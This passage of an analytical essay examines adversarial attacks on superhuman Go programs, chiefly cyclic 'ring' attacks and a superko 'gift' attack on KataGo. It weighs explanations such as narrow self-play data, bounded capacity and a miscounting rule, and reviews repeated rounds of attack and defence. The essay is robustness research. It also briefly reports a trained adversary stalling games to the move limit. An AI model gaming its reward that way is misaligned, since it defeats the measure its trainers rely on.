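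Bubeck and Sellke apply the formula to real data, an exercise they call "highly speculative". For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they estimate the effective dimension at between 15 and 150, since digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. This gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In another team's experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is rough, but much better than the old rule of thumb of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion.

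In 2023, a commenter in an online discussion of the KataGo attack extended this estimate to Go. Go networks tend to have about 100 million parameters. If Go is about as hard as ImageNet, and ImageNet requires 100 billion parameters, then Go networks are about a thousand times too small to eliminate most of these weaknesses. This is a guess based on a speculative estimate. At the low end of the ImageNet range, the factor would be a hundred, and there is no particular reason to think that Go and ImageNet are equally hard.

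It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to KataGo. It covers only models whose training error is below the level of noise in the labels, which in practice means they have partly memorised those labels. KataGo's value head learns from game results, which are noisy because the same position can lead to a win or a loss. But KataGo has played tens of millions of games, so its training positions almost certainly outnumber its parameters, and it probably can't memorise many individual results. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid their conclusion. They believe that versions of the law might hold without noise, but they have not proved one.

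The original theorem's other assumptions matter less because later papers relax them. The theorem requires independent examples, whereas successive positions in a game are closely related. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to data in which each example depends on the one before. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) develops a version without the isoperimetry assumption.

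More fundamentally, smoothness is the wrong goal for Go. Filling one liberty can decide the game, so an accurate evaluation has to change sharply when that happens. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimate usually barely moves until just before the capture, which looks more like a failure to respond to an important change than an overreaction to a trivial one. A network a thousand times larger might be smooth enough to satisfy the law and still misjudge rings, because the law gives a minimum size for robustness but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be robust.

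### Agents that search

The theorems about geometry and smoothness concern fixed classifiers, which turn an input directly into an answer, but KataGo looks ahead before it moves. In the same online debate, another commenter objected that this search improves the policy during play and would find the best move given unlimited time.

This objection largely succeeds against the theorems. Bubeck and Sellke's result, for instance, applies only when small changes in the model's weights cause only small changes in its output. Search breaks this condition because a tiny difference between two scores can lead it to choose a different line of play.

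Search also seems to help with the closest thing Go has to an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lan and colleagues (2022), who added two carefully chosen moves to a position. KataGo then played badly with fewer than 50 visits, although the extra moves hardly changed its estimated win rate at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues regard the attack as unrealistic because KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and those moves implied that KataGo had just played a poor move.

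But the broader view still applies to an agent that searches, because a network with a fixed number of visits has limited computing time and is therefore bounded. Search is guaranteed to find the best move only as the number of visits grows without limit, and the cyclic adversary still won most of its games when KataGo made 10 million visits per move. The objection shows that these theorems don't prove Go programs must have blind spots, but it leaves open whether they do.

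### Failures that keep recurring

Gleave recalls that when he began the project, about half the people he told thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness in KataGo, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and demonstrating one was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident. He leaned toward the second view because other machine-learning systems had failed in similar ways and none had guaranteed worst-case performance. But he was unsure how easy a weakness would be to find.

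His reasoning is the core of the informal argument. Researchers found adversarial examples for image classifiers, then adversarial opponents for simulated robots, and then winning strategies against a strong copy of AlphaZero and KataGo. One participant in the online debate imagined asking people in 2015 where the failures would stop. Many might have wrongly predicted that the attacks would work on image classifiers but not on agents that learn by playing one another, or that they would fail against a vastly superhuman Go program.

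Wang and colleagues reason similarly. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than any human, and because Go is a contest, good average play should have been a better guide to worst-case play than in most domains. If KataGo has a serious blind spot, many less capable systems probably have one too.

Repairs have a poor record as well. Shafahi and colleagues recount that researchers proposed a series of defences for image classifiers, most of which new attacks quickly broke. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke a set of defences presented at one conference that year.

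The pattern is real and deserves a lot of weight, but it doesn't show that boundedness is the cause. Every system on the list is a deep neural network trained mainly to do well on average, so the pattern supports the claim that such networks have serious gaps at least as strongly as the claim that every bounded agent does. The same commenter also reported exploiting AlphaZero at Connect Four in a small 2018 project. If that is right, the example fits this view poorly, because computers have completely solved Connect Four, so the game was not too large to master.

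The list is also biased towards successes, because a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Published failures, such as the chess attacks by Timbers and colleagues, are hard to interpret.

People are the obvious test of the general claim, because they are also bounded agents that learn. Another participant in the debate doubted that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit as the adversary exploits KataGo. This seems right, and if it is, not every bounded agent has gaps this severe. But nobody can test this properly, because it would take millions of games against a frozen copy of Carlsen that never tires or learns from a loss. The real Carlsen would notice after a few defeats and change his play, so a person may have gaps that an opponent can use only once or twice.

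### Predictions after each repair

The participant who imagined asking people in 2015 also challenged anyone who thinks enough training will remove these failures to say which systems will no longer have them, preferably in a form that researchers can test soon. Another commenter had called the cyclic attack a curiosity that new training would almost certainly fix. The challenger replied that fixing one weakness does not show that it was the last, and doubted that anyone would offer odds of 1,000 to 1 against finding another in 50 researcher-years of looking.

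That demand is fair, but it applies equally to those who expect the failures to continue. They predict that each repair will leave further gaps, whether the agent learned from self-play, from a varied pool of opponents or from human games. If narrow self-play is the cause, training against sufficiently varied opponents would largely remove the gaps.

The evidence so far fits both this view and the view that self-play is to blame. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on defending Go programs, reports that three kinds of defence worked against known adversaries but failed against new ones that played in qualitatively different ways. The defended programs still learned at least partly by self-play, so someone who blames self-play would also have expected these failures.

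The prediction is also very hard to refute as it stands, because an attacker who finds nothing may have given up too early. This nearly happened with the cyclic attack. Gleave recalls that after the team patched KataGo against the passing exploit, they doubted their method could beat the patched version and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because some processors were idle, and a few days later the adversary suddenly began to win.

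A testable version of this view must specify how much effort an attack takes and how much damage it does. If every program keeps some gap, but finding it takes more compute than training the program did, or using it requires superhuman precision, then the view is correct but matters little in practice. One participant in the debate sketched the kind of theorem that would make it matter: in any sufficiently complex game, an attacker who can simulate an agent can beat it using some known fraction of the compute that trained it. None of the arguments above comes close to proving this, so for now researchers have to estimate the fraction from experience.

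Based on the cyclic attack, someone who holds this view could predict that after each of the next several repairs, an attacker using about 14% of the victim's training compute will again find a strategy that wins most games and that a strong amateur can learn. The prediction would fail if several independent teams used that much compute against a repaired program and found no attacks, or only attacks that no human could carry out.

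## The view that the network learned a rule that does not generalise

Narrow training data and limited capacity might explain why KataGo has weaknesses, but not why it fails on rings in particular. Wu, who wrote KataGo, thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that gives the right answer for almost every group but counts a ring's liberties several times over. KataGo then treats a ring with few liberties left as safe and does nothing to save it.

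### How a local count goes wrong

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer computes new values for every point on the board from the previous layer's values at that point and the eight points around it, so each layer moves information by only one point. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message passes down a line of people.

One natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own, to the north, and is connected to other stones of its group to the east and west. If a total of 3 arrives from the east and 1 from the west, the network passes 4 on to the west and 2 on to the east. The full count at this stone is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. In general, if stone *i* has *ℓ*ᵢ liberties of its own, the total that passes from it to a neighbouring stone *j* is

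$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where *k* runs over the other stones of the group next to *i*. Leaving out *j* stops a total from going straight back where it came from.

This works if the group is shaped like a tree, with only one route along the stones between any two of them. Each liberty then reaches each stone exactly once. On a ring, every liberty can reach a stone from both directions, and the totals keep going round because the ring has no end.

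A ring of 20 stones around the edge of a 6-by-6 square might have 8 liberties in all. After 20 layers, the totals from each direction have gone all the way round the ring, so a stone with no liberties of its own has a count of 16. After 40 layers, the count is 32. Stopping after about ten layers would give roughly the right answer for this ring, but would miss the far end of a longer chain.

This example is simplified. Each layer has its own weights, so the network could count differently in different layers, and KataGo also pools some information across the whole board. Wu claims that handling large rings correctly requires some record of where each liberty came from or which stones the count has already included. Keeping such a record uses more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, should cause no trouble, because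 a few layers can recognise the whole shape and such rings appear constantly.

### Two rules that agree in ordinary games

Wu describes two simple rules that the network could have learned. One counts each empty point next to the group once. The other adds up the empty points next to each stone, moving outward through the group without backtracking, and subtracts something where the group touches the same empty point from several sides. The first rule is more elegant, but the second takes less memory. The second rule has the same flaw as code that explores a set of connected places without recording which ones it has already visited. Programmers often make this mistake, and the resulting code works on trees but fails on loops.

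Ordinary games rarely show which rule is right. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news.

However, on the assumptions used earlier, misjudging a captured ring in even one game in a thousand would add about 0.0035 to KataGo's average training loss. That is more than the 0.002 by which a slight improvement on ordinary positions reduced the loss. Wu's explanation therefore requires misjudged rings to occur in far fewer than 0.1% of games. This is plausible, because most rings in self-play probably survive, and the network is right to judge those safe.

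The 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Its author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would learn basic concepts such as liberties and living groups robustly, since Go has so few concepts. In the discussion below the post, Wu suggests that a learner might settle on a slightly different concept because the network can compute it more easily and the data hardly ever penalise the difference.

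Wu was more than 70% confident that the main cause was the network's structure combined with scarce data, even if he had some details wrong. He acknowledged having no direct confirmation that the network adds up liberties in this way.

### Whether rings are really the problem

The post's author doubted that miscounting could fully explain the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving groups with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his hypothesis, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring but consistently fails when there is one.

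He also reported that in many positions from the attack, breaking the ring removes the error, even if the enemy group inside stays surrounded. This can happen with a crosscut, where two stones of each colour meet diagonally, so the ring no longer connects to itself but the group inside still can't get out. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay inside or outside the ring.

Wu then tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero, and all three misjudged them badly. Different teams had trained these programs separately, so an accident in KataGo's training is unlikely to explain the errors.

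These tests are good evidence that the ring matters, but they don't show that the network miscounts the ring's liberties. A counting error also may not be the whole explanation. KataGo's hand-coded inputs already mark stones with three liberties or fewer, so the network doesn't need to count the liberties of a group close to capture. Yet KataGo often keeps predicting a win with high confidence until one move before it loses the ring. The faulty rule may be a broader one for judging whether a group is alive, which includes counting liberties.

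The problem may also extend beyond complete rings. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo can misjudge a ring with one stone missing, perhaps because the network treats stones that could easily connect as though they already had. Partway through its training, the adversary was beating KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. It won almost no games this way when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. The network therefore seems to misjudge several kinds of large group, but search corrects its errors more easily when the groups are not rings.

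Even if Wu is right about rings, his hypothesis explains only that blind spot, and not the passing exploit or a later attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

### Why this is a separate explanation

Wu's hypothesis depends on both the data and the network's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others that fit the same data. The bias leads the network to add up liberties without checking for repeats, and the narrow data do not correct this rule. Narrow data alone would not be enough, because a network that had learned from ordinary groups to count each empty point only once could handle a ring it had never seen.

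The hypothesis also doesn't imply that every bounded agent must have gaps like this. An ordinary computer can easily count a ring's liberties, and a network with a different structure might learn the right rule from the same games.

Researchers could test the narrower claim about counting by giving the network the exact number of liberties of every group as an input and training it on ordinary self-play. If it still misjudged rings, miscounting could not be the main cause.

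A poor inductive bias could also combine with the cycling that sometimes occurs in self-play. When a member of the attack team asked whether the fault lay in convolutional networks or in AlphaZero-style training, one commenter answered "Why not both?" and imagined a network that can't learn to recognise rings in general. An attacker learns to make rings in the top left corner, and the network learns to avoid them there. The attacker then switches to the top right. While the network learns to avoid rings there, it forgets about the top left, so the attacker can eventually go back. The network can't stop making rings altogether, because it could not win at Go that way.

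This shows that the two explanations are compatible, but the cycle depends on the network forgetting. When Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a series of adversaries, each new version still usually beat the earlier adversaries, as long as it used a little search. They think this was because the training window was large enough to keep the older games. New attacks still worked, so a network can keep failing even without a cycle.

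### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's activations, the values its layers compute for a given position. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that a ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. The difference barely affected the score and did not change the best move or the fate of any group. They built one pair by hand, took another from a game between KataGo and one of the researchers, and adapted a third from a game against the adversary.

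Layer 26 of the network has 256 channels, each holding one value for every point on the board. Breaking the ring changed the values across the whole board in two or three of these channels but caused no comparable change in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original KataGo with a later version trained on rings, giving both the same ring position. They did not stand out in a control comparison between two positions where the ring was already broken.

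This strongly suggests that the network responds to the ring itself rather than to another feature of the positions. It is weaker evidence about how the error arises. The version trained on rings began to differ from the original well before layer 26, with a pronounced gap around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause.

A change across the whole board looks more like a judgement of the overall position than a count of one group's liberties. The activations also change sign depending on whose turn it is, as a judgement of who is ahead might. But the channels can't be tracking only who is winning, because they also differed, though less strongly, when the ring was safe and KataGo was ahead in both positions.

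A more direct test would be to take the values of these channels from the position with the broken ring and insert them while the network evaluates the complete ring. If KataGo then judged the complete ring correctly, that would show that these channels carry the error, though not where it starts.

### Replacing the convolutions

If passing information between neighbouring points causes the error, a network that moves information differently might avoid it. The simplest change would be larger convolutional filters, so that each layer takes in points further away. One participant in the discussion of the article by Gleave and colleagues didn't expect this to fix the problem, but thought it might force the attacker to make larger rings or search longer for a way to make them.

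Larger filters would carry the totals round the 20-stone ring in fewer layers, but the totals would still go round. KataGo's network already has enough layers to pass information across the board.

A test of larger filters would also be hard to interpret if the new network were trained on KataGo's existing games. Rings are usually safe in those games, so even a network with adequate filters could learn that rings are safe in general. The attack team thought training a vision transformer from scratch on new self-play games would give a clearer answer.

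Tseng and colleagues later trained a vision transformer to play Go. Their network divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points, and in every layer each patch can take in information directly from any other. Information about a liberty on the far side of a ring can therefore reach a stone without passing through the stones in between. The network had 16 layers and used the same inputs and output layers as KataGo's, but it trained only on games that transformers had played against themselves.

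The transformer was about as strong as the best human players when it searched tens of thousands of positions per move. The team's web page *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack and found this easier than attacking retrained versions of KataGo.

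Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same method for comparison. The adversary trained to beat the transformer was also very effective against this network, so its attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers.

The transformer still lost to the adversary on 13-by-13 boards. It should do much better on small boards, where rings are shorter, if the problem is that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring. The researchers also built an 11-by-11 position that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits, giving White a 79.9% chance on average although Black was winning. After they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%.

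A strong program without a convolutional network has the same weakness, so convolution cannot be the sole cause. Convolution may still make the weakness slightly worse. During training, the small convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did.

The result seems to weaken the explanation based on telephone-style message passing more than Wu's broader idea, since the network could still have learned a simple rule that fails on rings. A transformer can also learn to pass totals from stone to stone, and it too may need extra memory to avoid counting stones twice. Before the experiment, Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

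Like KataGo, the transformer learned by self-play, so its training games probably contained very few rings under attack. Its training used less than 4% as much compute as KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might not have the weakness. Training this one for longer seems less likely to remove it, because the vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of decreasing as the transformer became stronger.

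The transformer's one loss to a professional does point to positions missing from its training. Ryan Li beat it after playing the Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo also handled badly. KataGo's developers had fixed the problem by adding positions from this opening to the self-play games, but the transformer's training didn't include them. The same weakness seems to have returned in a different kind of network trained without those positions.

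### A short rule with no useful approximations

Nim helps to separate missing coverage from a poor inductive bias. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, we write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even.

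For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 counters are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has a single 1, so the player to move can force a win. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every column even.

This rule is short, but rough versions of it are useless. Consider a game with ten heaps, each equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7. Whatever the first nine heaps contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the tenth makes the player to move lose. A rule that handles nine heaps perfectly and ignores the tenth therefore predicts the winner no better than always picking the player to move. A network that learns through small adjustments would have very little to build on, because getting the rule partly right would not improve its predictions.

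Some of the difficulty would come from positions that training never reached. Five heaps of up to 7 counters have 32,768 possible positions, so training could visit all of them and the network could memorise the answers. Ten heaps have about a billion and twenty have about 10^18, so training can visit only a tiny share of the positions as the number of heaps grows.

But these unseen positions follow the same pattern as the ones in the training data. Call a position lost if the player to move loses. If we compare two lost positions in binary, writing a one wherever their digits differ and a zero elsewhere, the result is another lost position. In the ten-heap game, about thirty random lost positions are usually enough to generate all 134 million this way. A learner that looked for this kind of pattern would need very few examples to find the rule, but other learners might not find it from millions.

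Self-play would give the network some easier examples, because games end with few heaps left. When only two heaps remain, the player to move loses exactly when the heaps are equal. The network would still have to infer the general rule from such cases, and more positions of the same kind might not help it do so. Limited memory or computing time would not explain a failure either, since a person can apply the rule with pencil and paper.

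Rings in Go should be easier to learn than Nim in one respect. If Wu is right, KataGo's rule is already correct for nearly every group, so training on examples of rings could correct it where it fails. In Nim, there is no nearly correct rule to start from.

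## Whether training on the missing positions closes the gap

If KataGo misjudges rings because its training games hardly ever included one under attack, adding such positions should improve its judgment. Supporters of all three explanations would expect the attack that supplied the new positions to stop working, but they disagree about what happens when someone then trains a new attacker.

People who blame self-play expect each new attack to take more effort to find than the last, while people who think every bounded agent keeps gaps expect the effort to stay roughly the same. If the network learned a faulty rule, training on the new examples might replace it, in which case every cyclic attack should fail, including those missing from the training data. The network might instead keep the rule and memorise exceptions, in which case a slightly different ring of stones should still beat it.

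### KataGo's own repair

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu said the training on cyclic positions that began in December 2022 was a very early experiment to see whether a tiny percentage of them would force the network to learn about rings. The share of self-play games that started from such positions later grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent, as online players found other configurations and the developers added them.

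This is very little compared with an earlier project of Wu's. He wanted KataGo to learn Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a classic problem that strong programs all failed, and started about 70% of its self-play games from positions in that problem, as the trading firm Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes. But even 0.08% is enough to matter. On the assumptions used earlier, misjudging rings at that rate would add this much to the average training loss:

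$$0.0008 \times \frac{1}{2} \times 6.9 \approx 0.0028$$

That is more than the 0.002 that a slight improvement on ordinary positions is worth, so training should no longer neglect these positions.

Training on the missing positions soon stopped the original adversary from winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a May 2023 network that had received this new training. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had received more than twice as much of the new training. The last column below compares the compute used to train each adversary, including any training inherited from an earlier adversary, with the compute used to train its victim.

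| KataGo network | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift (not cyclic) | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits. But the researchers trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 processor), and it beat the May network. That is less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the network itself.

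The bigger ring also beat networks from before the February repair. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games, more than the adversary trained specifically against that network did. So the gap existed before the repair, and the added positions did not cover it.

The repairs may still have left attackers with fewer options. The adversary trained against the December network built almost the same shape inside its ring in every game, whereas the original adversary had varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier repair had closed off the alternatives.

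### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on superko, a rule that forbids recreating an earlier board position, rather than on rings. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo adds a stone to a single stone of its own, making a pair that the adversary can capture. After the capture, KataGo needs to take one stone back, but superko forbids this because it would restore the position from before KataGo added the stone. A dead group of the adversary's then comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses.

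A human would not offer the two stones. Tseng and colleagues found the mistake strange because KataGo had trained with superko rules and one of its inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. But that input describes the current position, so it presumably doesn't flag a forbidden recapture two moves later. Offering the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu's best guess was that the network has overgeneralised from harmless cases. He said that shapes like those in the gift positions come up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, so superko doesn't matter. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the right move. When Wu changed the rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

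Like his account of rings, this explanation involves a rule that works in nearly every game but fails where an attacker wants it to. It makes the faulty-rule view more plausible, since that view now covers more than one blind spot. It also makes the view less distinct from the coverage argument, because both blind spots arose where the training games put almost no pressure on the network to learn anything better.

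After learning of the attack, Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions, so training on rings probably did not cause this gap either. This weakness is also less serious than the ring, because the error is only two or three moves deep and a little more search usually exposes it. Pelrine has reproduced the attack against KataGo at a single visit, but according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it requires more precision at higher visits and is hard for humans to learn.

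### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's repairs relied on positions supplied by people. Tseng and colleagues also tried to automate the process. They started with the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had first attacked. They trained it to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of the network's training games were against a frozen copy of the adversary, and the rest were self-play.

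In each round, the victim was soon beating the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but rarely in all of them, even though the adversary played badly. It also kept beating adversaries from earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, which the victim never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary, including all the training back to the original cyclic adversary, took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

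| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Every adversary in the series used a ring. The adversary's own group inside the ring changed the most. In round 2, this group was very large. In rounds 4 to 6, it was small, and the adversary claimed territory first and let the victim cut the group off at the edge. In rounds 7 and 8, the group contained kos, places where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth adversary eventually settled on a small diamond of stones, which the victim surrounded with a square.

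The nine adversaries formed a single lineage, so the researchers also trained two adversaries from outside it directly against the final victim. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. It still found a ring attack, this time using bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the team's site, the victim makes its first joint on move 24 and has a large ring by move 102. The adversary then threatens to split a joint. The victim connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have escaped by capturing any one of several adversary stones.

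This outsider won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's compute, but only 4% at 4,096. The other outsider began its games by passing several times, then built a different ring. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

At moderate levels of search, the nine rounds seem to have achieved little against new attackers. The bamboo-joint adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the unrepaired KataGo. At high levels of search the new attackers mostly failed, but their failure doesn't show that the victim was safe, since the ninth adversary found a strategy that worked at those levels. The new attackers might also have improved with more training, as the original adversary did when it suddenly began to win.

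The defence also weakened KataGo. With both programs making 4,096 visits, the unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the final victim. Some of this loss of strength may be due to the researchers turning off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to keep the experiment simple.

### Too few attacks or too little generalisation

People who blame self-play can argue that this training was still narrow, because the nine adversaries came from one lineage and used one kind of attack, and 82% of the victim's games were against itself. Wu argues that rings differ in far more ways than nine adversaries could cover. The ring may have a large eye (an enclosed space that helps a group survive), a small one or none, and any eye may or may not be part of the loop. The ring's connections may be loose or solid, and the group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing to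 capture an outside group, making eyes of its own, or both. These choices give 90 combinations, before counting the size of the ring, the liberties of each group or any kos. An adversary has no incentive to explore the rest once it finds one that wins.

They can also point out that finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim against them, an average of 568 GPU-days per attack compared with 31 per defence. The victim learned quickly when it had attacks to train on, but there were too few of them. Tseng and colleagues similarly think that, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

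The same ratio is a problem for anyone defending a real system, however, because they have to find every strategy that works against it, when an attacker needs only one.

People who think every bounded agent keeps some blind spots can reply that KataGo should not have needed separate training for each variant. Human players find the differences between the variants subtle and the rings equally easy to beat. The defence is nearly always to capture the group inside before the ring is captured, and an amateur can do this virtually every time. KataGo had far more practice than any amateur, since even at the original rate of 0.08%, ten million self-play games include 8,000 that start from cyclic positions. If so many examples don't prepare it for a ring with a different group inside, they are unlikely to prepare it for something as different as the gift attack.

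Their forecast has also been fairly accurate. Someone who expected attackers to keep succeeding with about 14% of the victim's compute would have been right about both of KataGo's later networks. Only the ninth adversary needed clearly more compute, at 26%. Pelrine has carried out the bigger-ring attack by hand against the December 2023 version.

The evidence that the network generalises poorly is strong, but it doesn't show that limited memory and computing time are the reason. Amateurs have the same kinds of limits, yet they need only one explanation. The network and the amateurs differ in what they learn from an example. This fits the version of the faulty-rule view in which the network memorises exceptions. The changes in the group inside the ring suggest that each repaired victim had learned to recognise particular inner shapes as dangerous, rather than the ring around them. Nobody seems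 to have tested this directly, for instance by keeping the ring fixed and changing only the group inside.

One participant in the same forum thread proposed also training KataGo on toroidal Go, which uses a board whose opposite edges join. Rings apparently arise more often there, so the network would get more varied examples without anyone having to write them. If it could then handle rings it had never trained on when playing on an ordinary board, the result would favour the coverage argument. If it still failed, even varied examples would not have been enough to correct the rule.

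### How the cost of attack should grow

The best way to distinguish between these views is to measure how the difficulty of finding a new attack grows with the number of distinct attacks in the victim's training. A suitable measure of difficulty, proposed by Tseng and colleagues, is the least compute that any training method would need to produce an adversary that beats the victim at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper bound, since an untried method might need less compute.

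A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose there are *M* kinds of attack, and an attacker is equally likely to come across any of them. Developing one costs *c*, whether or not it works. Each attack in the victim's training protects it against *g* kinds, with no overlap. After training on *k* attacks, the victim is safe against a fraction *kg/M* of them, so the expected cost of finding one that works is

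$$C(k) = \frac{c}{1 - kg/M}$$

If each attack in training protects against nine of the 90 kinds of ring above, nine attacks make the next one ten times as hard to find. If each protects only against its own kind, the next one is just 11% harder to find. If the number of kinds is practically unlimited, as the bounded-agent view implies, new attacks never get harder to find. Nine rounds therefore could not distinguish an endless supply of attacks from a supply of 90 that the network has to learn one at a time. After 80 attacks the difference would be obvious, because the next attack would be nine times as hard to find if the supply were 90 and no harder if it were endless.

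If a network memorised exceptions and then learned the right rule, ring attacks would stay easy to find for a while, then suddenly become much harder to find for every kind of ring at once. The gift attack would be no harder to find than before.

The GPU-days used in the nine-round experiment are a poor measure of how the compute needed changed across rounds. They rose from 238 in round 1 to 1,005 in round 9, even though the ninth adversary trained against less search. But the researchers stopped some runs when the victim's search began to take a lot of compute and others when they reached a compute limit, and they deliberately ran the last one for longer. From round 4 on, they also changed a setting that probably made the victim play better during training. They think about 420 of the GPU-days in round 4 were unnecessary.

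The compute needed to train an adversary also depends on luck. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days beyond what it inherited, while the one with the bigger ring took 293 from the same starting point and did better against the December network at high search. This nearly fourfold difference between two runs is about as large as the apparent rise over nine rounds. Training can also take longer when an adversary learns an unhelpful strategy. At one stage, the gift adversary learned to drag out its games until they hit the move limit, which happened in 59% of games before the researchers began counting such games as losses.

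A useful experiment would keep the target win rate and the amount of search the same, use several adversaries for each victim, and tune them to each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which is not about Go, tested six defences against 432 attackers that differed in their training settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. A researcher who reused settings that had worked on an earlier victim could therefore conclude that a program was robust when the attack was just badly tuned.

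The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. At 568 GPU-days each, 80 attacks would take about 45,000 GPU-days, more than the entire training of the May 2024 network. MADRID, a recent method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, might produce many kinds of ring with little compute. It requires no training, works with any kind of agent, and searches directly for a varied collection of situations that the agent handles badly. However, a ring requires dozens of well-placed stones, and the victim would also have to reach the position in a real game.

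*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) instead trains a group of agents together and rewards them for developing strategies that do well in self-play but badly against or alongside one another. Earlier methods of this kind often produced agents that sabotaged the game, which the new method is meant to prevent. Training all the agents at once exposes and corrects weaknesses as they arise. The paper compares this benefit to what self-play provides in zero-sum games, but Go programs trained through self-play still have blind spots.

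### KataGo in 2026

The networks in these experiments are now out of date. According to KataGo's public training log, version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, and self-play began switching to them in late August. A transformer with much less training has already proved vulnerable to rings, so the switch alone is unlikely to have fixed the problem. The log has no entry about cyclic positions or tests against adversaries.

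An earlier KataGo release, version 1.16.4, addressed blind spots in a limited way. According to its release notes, if a user analysing a game steps forward until the search finds a good move it had missed, the search is far more likely to find that move when the user steps back. This helps users study positions, but it doesn't change the network, and in a match nobody is there to point out the move.

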